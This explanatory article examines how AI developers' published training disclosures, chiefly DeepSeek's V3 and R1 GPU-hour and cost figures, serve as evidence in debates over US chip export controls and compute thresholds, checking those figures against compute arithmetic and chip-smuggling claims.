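# Open training disclosures as evidence in AI policy debates

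## What developers publish about training, and why policymakers use it

A training disclosure is a developer's published account of how it trained an AI model. It may cover some or all of the chips, computing time, data, methods and safety steps. Developers write these accounts mostly for other engineers, in technical reports that accompany a model's release. Legislators, regulators and policy analysts also use them as evidence of what AI development costs, what hardware it needs and which rules developers could work under. The leading companies publish very little about their training, so the evidence comes from a small number of other developers, above all the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its value depends heavily on how well their experience applies to the companies that disclose little.

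### What the figures count

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers while the model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates it at six FLOP per parameter per token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name with 32 billion parameters, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase. Multiplying six by 32 billion by 5.5 trillion gives about 10^24 FLOP for that phase, a one followed by 24 zeros.

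Many developers report hardware time instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, a reader needs to know which chip the developer used and what share of its peak speed the training run achieved, known as utilisation. Utilisation was about 41% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Crashes and restarts also add hours without adding training. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, training on 5.5 trillion tokens would take roughly 780,000 GPU-hours, but the running times they give for the same phase, 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, come to about 980,000.

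Most published figures describe the final training run, which produced the released model. They leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which can use a great deal of computing time. Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. They add in a footnote that the team first worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the count excludes that work. It does include some trial and error, because in the later stages of training the team ran several versions side by side with different settings and kept the best. What counts as the "final run" is partly a bookkeeping choice, so two developers can honestly define it differently.

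### Three levels of disclosure

A closed developer sells access to its models but publishes neither their weights (the trained parameters) nor their training details. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, with a system card of more than 300 pages. A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing and safety. Less than a page of this one covers training data and process. In that section, Anthropic lists the broad kinds of data (public web text, public and private datasets, text generated by other models), explains how its web crawler behaves and says it removed duplicates. The section doesn't include the parameter count, compute or hardware. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

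Other closed developers disclose no more. OpenAI began its 2026 account of how it trained GPT-5.6 with the words "diverse datasets". EU law now requires developers to disclose a little more about their data, and OpenAI completed the required public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra. On the question about private datasets from third parties, the company ticked "yes", named none and gave a general description.

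An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The most common example in policy debates is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but saves computation by using only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of data, which it did not release, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The company reported a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its technical report also describes the engineering at length, including how the company stored numbers at low precision to save time and memory, and how it scheduled communication between chips so that they could keep calculating while data moved.

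The developer of a fully open model releases the data and the training code as well as the weights. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published the training tokens, the code, the training logs and snapshots of the model from each stage, so a researcher can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the documents behind it. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released another fully open model, Apertus, in September 2025. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the largest version of Apertus took more than 6 million GPU-hours over roughly three months on a public supercomputer.

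A developer that releases a model's weights may still disclose little about its training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a 100-point scale, and the scores of open-model developers varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The overall mean was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The index also covers matters such as usage policies and economic impact, so a company can score low even if it publishes a detailed report on computing time, as DeepSeek did.

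Developers tend to publish less detail about how they trained more capable models. This is a more serious difficulty for policy, because the best-documented training runs are the least like those that most worry regulators. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026 has four closed models at the top and four open-weight models behind them. The fully open models are smaller projects. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 mainly with open models of similar size, and claim to have narrowed the gap to the best of those.

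### Why the leading developers stopped publishing

Developers of closed models once disclosed more about their models' size and cost. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told the Just Security podcast in early 2025 that the leading American companies stopped sharing this information after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. After that, he said, outsiders did not know the architecture or cost of the newest models, and often did not know their size. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, was a partial exception.

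OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states the new policy most clearly. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It kept to this even in a chart that plots performance against training compute to show that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's results from much smaller models. The chart sets GPT-4's compute at 1, so readers can see that some of the predictions came from models with at most a ten-thousandth of that compute, but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

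Developers have a competitive reason to withhold training details, since a working recipe spares a rival the cost of finding one. OpenAI did not explain the safety reason in 2023, beyond promising to show more to outside parties who could advise on the balance between secrecy and openness. Anthropic explained it more fully in its 2026 card. The company fears speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards, and it fitted Fable 5 with filters that block help with frontier model development. The card's examples of such work include pretraining pipelines and the infrastructure for training across many chips, both of which DeepSeek explains in its publications. Either reason would lead a company to withhold details, so an outsider cannot tell from its conduct which one motivates it.

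Analysts had to estimate training costs, which Heim said they usually did by working out the compute from whatever facts were available and then pricing it. DeepSeek published a figure and its method, which he thought explained part of the attention the company received. By early February 2025, technology shares had fallen sharply, and commentators were arguing that American restrictions on chip sales had failed. Yet there was almost nothing to compare DeepSeek's figure with. Heim considered the model's efficiency roughly in line with a long trend of falling costs, and suspected that many people saw it as a break in the trend because they had no recent American figures.

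In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Greg Allen said that some of DeepSeek's improvements were new, while American firms already understood others and had kept them private. Both kinds looked new to the public and the press. Even careful readers of DeepSeek's report cannot tell them apart, because the missing information belongs to other companies.

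### The chip rules and the compute thresholds

Arguments based on training disclosures often concern two policies. One is the US control on exports of AI chips to China, which the Commerce Department administers. The department's rule of 7 October 2022 set limits on a chip's processing power (the number of operations it can perform each second) and its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips). Training a large model depends on both because developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow links is idle part of the time.

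The rule stopped sales of the A100, then the leading chip of the American company Nvidia, and of the forthcoming H100. Government sources told Allen that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a much slower chip from 2017. A chip that exceeded only one of the limits could still be sold, but the officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design one. Nvidia instead slowed the links of finished A100s and left their processing power intact. It could do this because it builds its chips so that it can alter them after manufacture, mainly to work around defects. It sold the modified A100 in China as the A800, and the H800 was the corresponding version of the H100.

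The H800 matches the H100 in calculation speed but has weaker links between chips, so accounts of it can seem to contradict each other. Allen calls it a degraded H100, whereas RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes it as matching the H100's performance.

Officials recognised the problem within a month or two, by both accounts, but the government did not extend the limits to the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Chinese companies could buy these chips legally for about a year, and they bought a great many. Nvidia then offered the H20, which complied with the 2023 rule through reduced computing speed, which RAND puts at 6.7 times below the H100's. The H20 still had high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, which matters a good deal when a finished model is answering users. Nvidia could still export the H20 to China in February 2025, and RAND's commentary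 urged the government to close this gap.

The other policy is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the compute used in the main phase of Olmo 3's training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, which places it in the class with the strictest duties. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the serious risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses a compute threshold.

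### Five uses of a disclosure

People in policy debates use training disclosures in five ways, and they have used DeepSeek's few lines about its chips and computing time in most of them. As a measurement, the 2.788 million GPU-hours show how much computing time it takes to train a strong model. The same lines are also DeepSeek's testimony that it used H800s, and Allen points out that a company with smuggled H100s would have had good reason to conceal them.

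Critics and defenders of the export controls both treat the disclosure as a test of them, since a strong Chinese model appeared two years after the first rule. Someone setting a compute threshold can also use the disclosure to calibrate it, because the disclosure pairs a known amount of compute with a known level of ability.

Finally, policymakers can use a disclosure as an existence proof, a single real case showing that something can be done. Olmo 3 and Apertus serve this purpose better than DeepSeek-V3 because their developers released the training data in full. A regulator who hears that no serious developer could do this can cite both as counterexamples. Neither case shows whether a company with a much larger model, and much more to lose, could do the same.

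## What DeepSeek's cost and compute figures measure

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 covers three stages of training. Pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text, took about 96% of the GPU hours. A shorter stage then extended the amount of text the model could handle at once, and post-training adapted it to answering questions and following instructions. In September 2025 the company published the same kind of breakdown for R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3 and released that January.

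| Model and stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: training R1-Zero, an experimental first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training the released model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
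| R1: total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek said that V3's total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to see how much it matters.) This is a big exclusion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tries each technique on small models, does a little tuning at large scale and then combines the techniques in one full training run. For example, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit arithmetic on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the published hours cover neither test.

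Allen was not quite right to tell Congress that the total excludes post-training, since it includes 5,000 GPU hours of it. But DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and 5,000 hours is almost certainly too little to cover that model's training as well.

### The price and the R1 figures

The dollar figure estimates what the training would have cost on rented chips, at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it actually paid for chips and electricity. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* breaks down the hours by stage and says it has no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China.

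An error in the assumed price per GPU-hour could change V3's estimated cost by half, but not by hundreds of millions of dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the cloud provider RunPod charged $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for an H100 in April 2026. At those rates, V3's hours would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million.

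DeepSeek first gave R1's cost, $294,000, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. R1 started from V3's pretrained model, so this cost comes on top of V3's and brings the total to just under $5.9 million. The reported GPU-hours match the running times in the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Running 512 chips for 198 hours gives about 101,000 GPU-hours, and running them for 80 hours gives about 41,000.

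The supplement also mentions other chips. DeepSeek prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, and NDTV's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train* noted that the company had never before acknowledged owning any. The cost table has no entry for this work, so R1's figure, like V3's, leaves out the experiments that came first. (Whether the chips in the table were really H800s is a separate question.)

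### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

DeepSeek published V3's model size, amount of training data and GPU hours, so an outsider can estimate its training compute from the size and data, estimate it separately from the GPU hours, and compare the results.

One way is to count parameters and tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which is where the factor of six in the rule of thumb comes from. For V3, counting only the parameters active on each token, the rule gives:

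6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*UberWeb* (2026) calls this the standard approximation, and likewise counts only the active parameters in models of V3's type. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many. Zhao and other DeepSeek engineers put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, slightly above the 222 billion given by the rule of thumb, probably because they also count the work of relating each token to the ones before it. Over the whole dataset, their figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

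The other way to estimate the compute is to start from the hardware. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. At that speed, DeepSeek's chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. The analyst multiplies this number by the utilisation, the fraction of the maximum speed that the chips achieved. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%, or 39% with the engineers' own count of operations.

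This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 35% comes from dividing one estimate by the other. An outsider can judge only whether 35% is believable, and it is. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the figure for Olmo 3 was about 41%. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, whose links between chips are slower. With only that range, the hardware method would give anything from 1.4 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so counting parameters and tokens is more precise when a developer discloses both.

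The chip's peak speed also sets a lower limit on GPU-hours. Even at full 16-bit speed without a pause, 3.3 × 10^24 operations would have taken about 920,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported almost three times as many, so its figure is not suspiciously low. The check is less reliable for detecting unreported hours, because if DeepSeek had used three times the hours it reported, utilisation would have been about 12%, which is poor but possible.

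The arithmetic also relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the released model, as the research group Epoch AI did in January 2025, but they cannot count the training tokens. Because the H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, the arithmetic would give the same result for either chip.

### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

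DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The number of operations is the same, so the run that reached 35% of the 16-bit peak reached only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the 8-bit figure at 23%, assuming DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which has a lower peak. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that the company uses the faster SXM version.

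Both percentages are approximate because DeepSeek kept part of the calculation at higher precision. For the same reason, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a member of the Olmo team, puts the gain from 8-bit training at less than double. An analyst who combines a utilisation figure for one precision with the peak speed for the other can easily get the compute wrong by a factor of two.

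Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. It attributed this to traffic between chips. Most of V3's parameters are in groups called experts, which are spread over many chips, and in most layers the model sends each token to eight of 256 experts. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic would take about 11 days over the network between servers, and that all of it could take longer than the 55-day run. To limit the delay, DeepSeek overlapped the traffic with calculation and, as Zhao and colleagues describe, designed the model so that no token goes to more than four servers.

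Epoch AI also estimated the cost of R1, before DeepSeek had published any computing time for it. The estimate was about $1 million, between three and four times the figure DeepSeek later gave. R1's training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to a question and training favours the ones that score well. Epoch AI had to guess the number of answers in each training step and used 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the real number was 512. The cost estimate would have been much further off if Epoch AI had not also greatly underestimated the chip time each answer took. Estimating V3's cost did not require such guesses, because DeepSeek had disclosed the main inputs.

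### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta had published similar figures for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. When the V3 report came out, Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure and is 11.5 times V3's. The ratio of operations is almost the same as the ratio of hours, so the two companies got about the same amount of useful arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. Meta's hours also imply a utilisation of about 35%, lower than the 38% to 43% it reported, presumably because the total includes interruptions and other work. DeepSeek saved money mainly by designing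 a model that needs far less arithmetic per token. Its engineering kept the chips busy enough to match Meta's efficiency on hardware with slower links, though one might have expected 8-bit arithmetic to put it ahead.

V3 also did better than Llama 3.1 405B on the benchmarks that Interconnects considered hardest, so the gain in efficiency was real. But Meta had chosen a dense design because it expected training to be more stable. Part of the elevenfold gap comes from that choice, and the gap is weak evidence of what closed developers were spending.

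In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the few cost figures from a closed developer, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but his figure, like DeepSeek's, is for the final training run. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B's final run would have cost $62 million. V3's final run therefore cost one-eleventh as much as Llama's and perhaps one-fifth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

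Some of this gap is ordinary progress. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports that Anthropic had trained its model at least nine months before Amodei wrote his essay, which means roughly six months or more before DeepSeek trained V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., January 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that cost $30 million would cost about $15 million six months later.

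### What DeepSeek spent as a company

Patel and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total resources. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20, and that about 10,000 of these were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. They estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

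These numbers are much less certain than V3's GPU-hours. Allen says they rest on anonymous industry sources, and the detailed breakdown is in a model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, so the public can't check how the firm derived its totals from those sources. The firm says it is "confident" only that spending on chips exceeded $500 million, less than a third of its estimate for servers. Interconnects had earlier quoted outside estimates equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, but the higher one came from Patel, so it is not independent support.

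SemiAnalysis also seems to have been wrong about R1. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left R1's computing time out of the original paper because the figure would reveal more chips than was consistent with its public account. DeepSeek eventually reported using 512 chips and about 5% of V3's computing time. That report could be false, but if it is true, it is a reason to be cautious about SemiAnalysis's other inferences.

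Even so, DeepSeek clearly spent much more than $5.6 million. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export controls. Interconnects guessed that pretraining experiments for V3 alone had used two to four times as much compute as DeepSeek reported for the final run. It recalled fine-tuning about a thousand models to settle the post-training recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier project. Based on the 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and DeepSeek's large stock of chips, Interconnects thought that a year of operations at the company would cost closer to $500 million.

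Denain and Wu provide better evidence on the general pattern, though none of it comes from DeepSeek. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of the companies' released models accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The margins of error are wide, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. If V3's $5.6 million made up a similar share, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing, plus whatever it spent on its other models.

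The SemiAnalysis total of $1.6 billion is an estimate of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had bought, so treating it as the "true cost" of V3 would also be a mistake. Fifty thousand chips running for a year provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's reported training would take 0.6% of them. The rest would be available for other research, answering users and High-Flyer's trading, and the servers would last for years after V3 was finished. No one has worked out how much of the total to charge to a single model.

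### How a final run became a budget

Willison wrote in December 2024 that a model near the frontier could now be trained for less than $6 million, which was fair as a description of the final run. Later writers compared that number with figures of a different kind. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) described it as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with roughly $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In late January 2025, Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million "what cost US AI companies billions".

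"The cost of training a model" can mean any of these amounts, and the size of DeepSeek's apparent advantage depends on which one is used. V3 was eleven times cheaper than Llama's final run and eighteen times cheaper than GPT-4o, if GPT-4o cost $100 million. Denain and Wu use an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. Dividing that $5 billion by DeepSeek's $5.576 million gives a ratio of about 900, which compares a year of one company's research with two months of one training run at another.

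DeepSeek was not to blame for the public's misreading of its cost figure, because it had already said that the figure left out research and experiments. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America analysts called the company's cost claim "misleading" because of that omission. Interconnects at first wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true", then added a note explaining that it meant the public's reading of them.

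The same thing happened when DeepSeek published R1's figures. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that R1's $294,000 training cost came on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* instead contrasted the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This compares the cost of adding reasoning to an existing model with the cost of building one from the start. TechSpot also gave the training time as 80 hours, which accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000.

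### What investors assumed in January 2025

DeepSeek published V3's cost in late December 2024, but technology shares fell about a month later, after the release of R1. OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train*, quoting Reuters, attributes the fall to fears that Nvidia and other leading AI companies could lose their dominance. DeepSeek had not yet given any cost for R1, so anyone who thought that R1 had cost $6 million was using V3's figure. The error was small because R1's own training added little to the cost.

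According to Patel and colleagues, the prevailing story was that DeepSeek was so efficient that the industry no longer needed more compute and had already built too much. This conclusion assumes that $5.6 million is close to everything a developer needs to spend, including on experiments, and that developers would respond to cheaper training by buying fewer chips. Patel and colleagues instead expected developers to use the savings to train more capable models, and reported that H100 prices were already rising.

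Investors may have had better reason to worry about prices. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's mark-up. A competitor willing to sell close to cost threatens the leading companies' profits no matter what it spent on training, though this is a weaker reason to expect lower demand for Nvidia's chips.

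Spending on compute has since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

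## Whether statements about chips and data can be checked

DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s is harder to check than its GPU-hour figure, and the company had good reason to make it whether or not it was true. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for about a year, but never the H100. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on smuggled H100s, admitting it would have exposed its suppliers to prosecution and endangered its future purchases. A strong model also impresses customers and recruits more when it was trained on weaker hardware.

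DeepSeek had a motive to lie about its chips, so a policymaker who relies on its statement needs to know what else supports it. But the motive is not evidence that DeepSeek lied, and the company could have chosen not to name a chip, as many developers do.

### What the engineering shows

V3's GPU-hours would agree with its estimated compute whether it was trained on H800s or H100s, because the two chips calculate at the same speed. The released weights also contain no record of which chip was used. The chips would differ in how long they spent waiting for data, but V3's utilisation is too close to Meta's on H100s to identify the chip.

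DeepSeek's engineering choices are more informative. Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other chips in the same server, from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 according to Zhao and colleagues. Those links matter most for tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer of a model across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results at every layer. DeepSeek reduced V3's memory use enough to train it without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say would have been inefficient over the H800's slow links. A team with H100s would have had less reason to do this.

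DeepSeek's methods for overlapping communication with calculation are weaker evidence. They mostly deal with traffic between servers, which crosses a separate network that could be just as slow in a cluster of H100s. Any developer training a model of this type would want to reduce that delay.

This evidence suggests that DeepSeek designed V3 for H800s and therefore had a good number of them. DeepSeek could still have used H100s in the same cluster or in the earlier experiments, since code written for slow links also runs on fast ones.

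### The University of Virginia analysis

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls. The university's analysts could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that the company's training methods could reach the reported efficiency on that hardware.

A fuller test would be to buy H800s, rewrite DeepSeek's kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) and see whether training sped up by the claimed factor of about 45. The analysts expected this to be slow and expensive, and thought simulation could offer some insight but no definite answer. They did not say what the 45-fold gain is measured against. That factor is about four times the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours to V3's.

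If a replication found that H800s were too slow, it would cast serious doubt on DeepSeek's account. A successful replication would show only that DeepSeek could have used H800s, not that it did, because H100s can do the same work at least as quickly.

The University of Virginia analysts suggested that investigators look instead for secondary signs that a company is using controlled chips, such as power consumption, materials and staffing. Power consumption can help investigators estimate how many chips a company has, but it is poor evidence of which kind, since an H100 and an H800 both draw up to about 700 watts. At 700 watts each, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 1.4 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment, while the 50,000 that Patel and colleagues attributed to the company would need 35 megawatts. An investigator who found that a company used far more power than its disclosed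 chips required would know that it had more chips than it had admitted to, and could start asking where they came from.

### The House committee's case

In the same week of April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, reached a much harsher conclusion, reporting that DeepSeek appeared to have built its model with American chips "that are prohibited from sale to China without an export license". The H800 fits this description because Nvidia has needed a licence to sell it to China since October 2023. The committee's statement would therefore be accurate even if DeepSeek had bought all its H800s legally before then.

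In its announcement of the report, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting around the controls. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) traces the number to SemiAnalysis, the firm that also produced the estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips, so the committee's figure is not a second, independent count.

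The total also mixes chips with different legal histories. It includes H100s, H20s, A100s and H800s, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls existed, and Nvidia could for a time sell the H800 and H20 legally. If SemiAnalysis is right about the H100s, DeepSeek or its parent company had access to chips that no one could lawfully have sold them in China. DeepSeek could still have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, even if it also had access to H100s.

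Sales records would be better evidence than estimates of a company's total stock. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore, and asked who ultimately used the chips. Nvidia responded publicly that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", according to Claims Journal. But even if Nvidia's own sales comply fully, its customers could resell the chips.

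Officials and Nvidia later contradicted each other more directly. According to NDTV's story on R1's cost, American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s acquired after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia knows what it sold to DeepSeek but may not know what DeepSeek bought from others, and a proven case of smuggling would have embarrassed Nvidia.

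### The Nvidia records

The committee then obtained internal documents from Nvidia. In a letter of 28 January to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar described how Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He quoted an internal Nvidia report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

The same words are in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report on V3. Moolenaar also quoted the Nvidia records as crediting an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", a phrase that is also in the introduction to DeepSeek's report. Nvidia's staff may have copied both into an internal update, so the records may not be independent confirmation from the company that made the chips.

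The dates of the documents would help settle this. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story, reports that the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024. DeepSeek published its V3 report at the end of December 2024. An Nvidia memo mentioning H800s would independently support the claim if it was written that summer, but would add very little if it was written after DeepSeek's publication. Moolenaar's letter gives no dates for the passages he quotes.

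The records still give some support to the H800 claim. Engineers who spent months helping DeepSeek tune its software would probably have known which chips it ran on, and Moolenaar quotes nothing to suggest that they found H100s. His argument also depends on the H800 claim. He complains that Nvidia's help undermined the controls by allowing DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance out of a deliberately weakened chip, which would make little sense if DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s. Yet in the same letter he repeats the committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek runs on restricted chips, without reconciling the two claims.

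Neither Nvidia nor DeepSeek has clarified this. The Standard reports that Nvidia, in its statement on the letter, argued that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. That argument does not address how DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment that Reuters sent outside business hours in China.

The claim about V3's final run is probably true. DeepSeek could have bought the chips legally, its engineering suits them, and the committee's chairman now relies on the claim. The evidence is much weaker on which other chips DeepSeek owned and which it used for earlier experiments.

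### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and this time it did not say what it had trained the model on. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash is a smaller model with 284 billion parameters. For V4-Pro, the rule of thumb gives:

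6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times V3's compute. But the report doesn't give the GPU-hours, number of chips or type of chip used for training, so outsiders cannot make a second estimate from hardware, as they could for V3. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4, a short summary of the model's properties and data, also omits the training hardware.

Xu and colleagues mention in passing that they "validated" one technique, a finer-grained way of overlapping communication with calculation, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The results they give are for generating text, with speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general use and up to 1.96 times in cases such as producing answers for reinforcement learning. So the technique worked on Huawei's chips, but this is no evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on them, although a reader could easily take it that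 way.

Other details suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, from the Hopper generation or newer, for at least some of its work on V4. Xu and colleagues refer to "our GPU cluster" when they describe post-training, but they call Huawei's chips NPUs. One of their programs uses distributed shared memory, a feature for exchanging data quickly between parts of a chip, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper. The chips could be H800s or H20s that DeepSeek bought legally, or H100s or newer chips that it did not buy legally.

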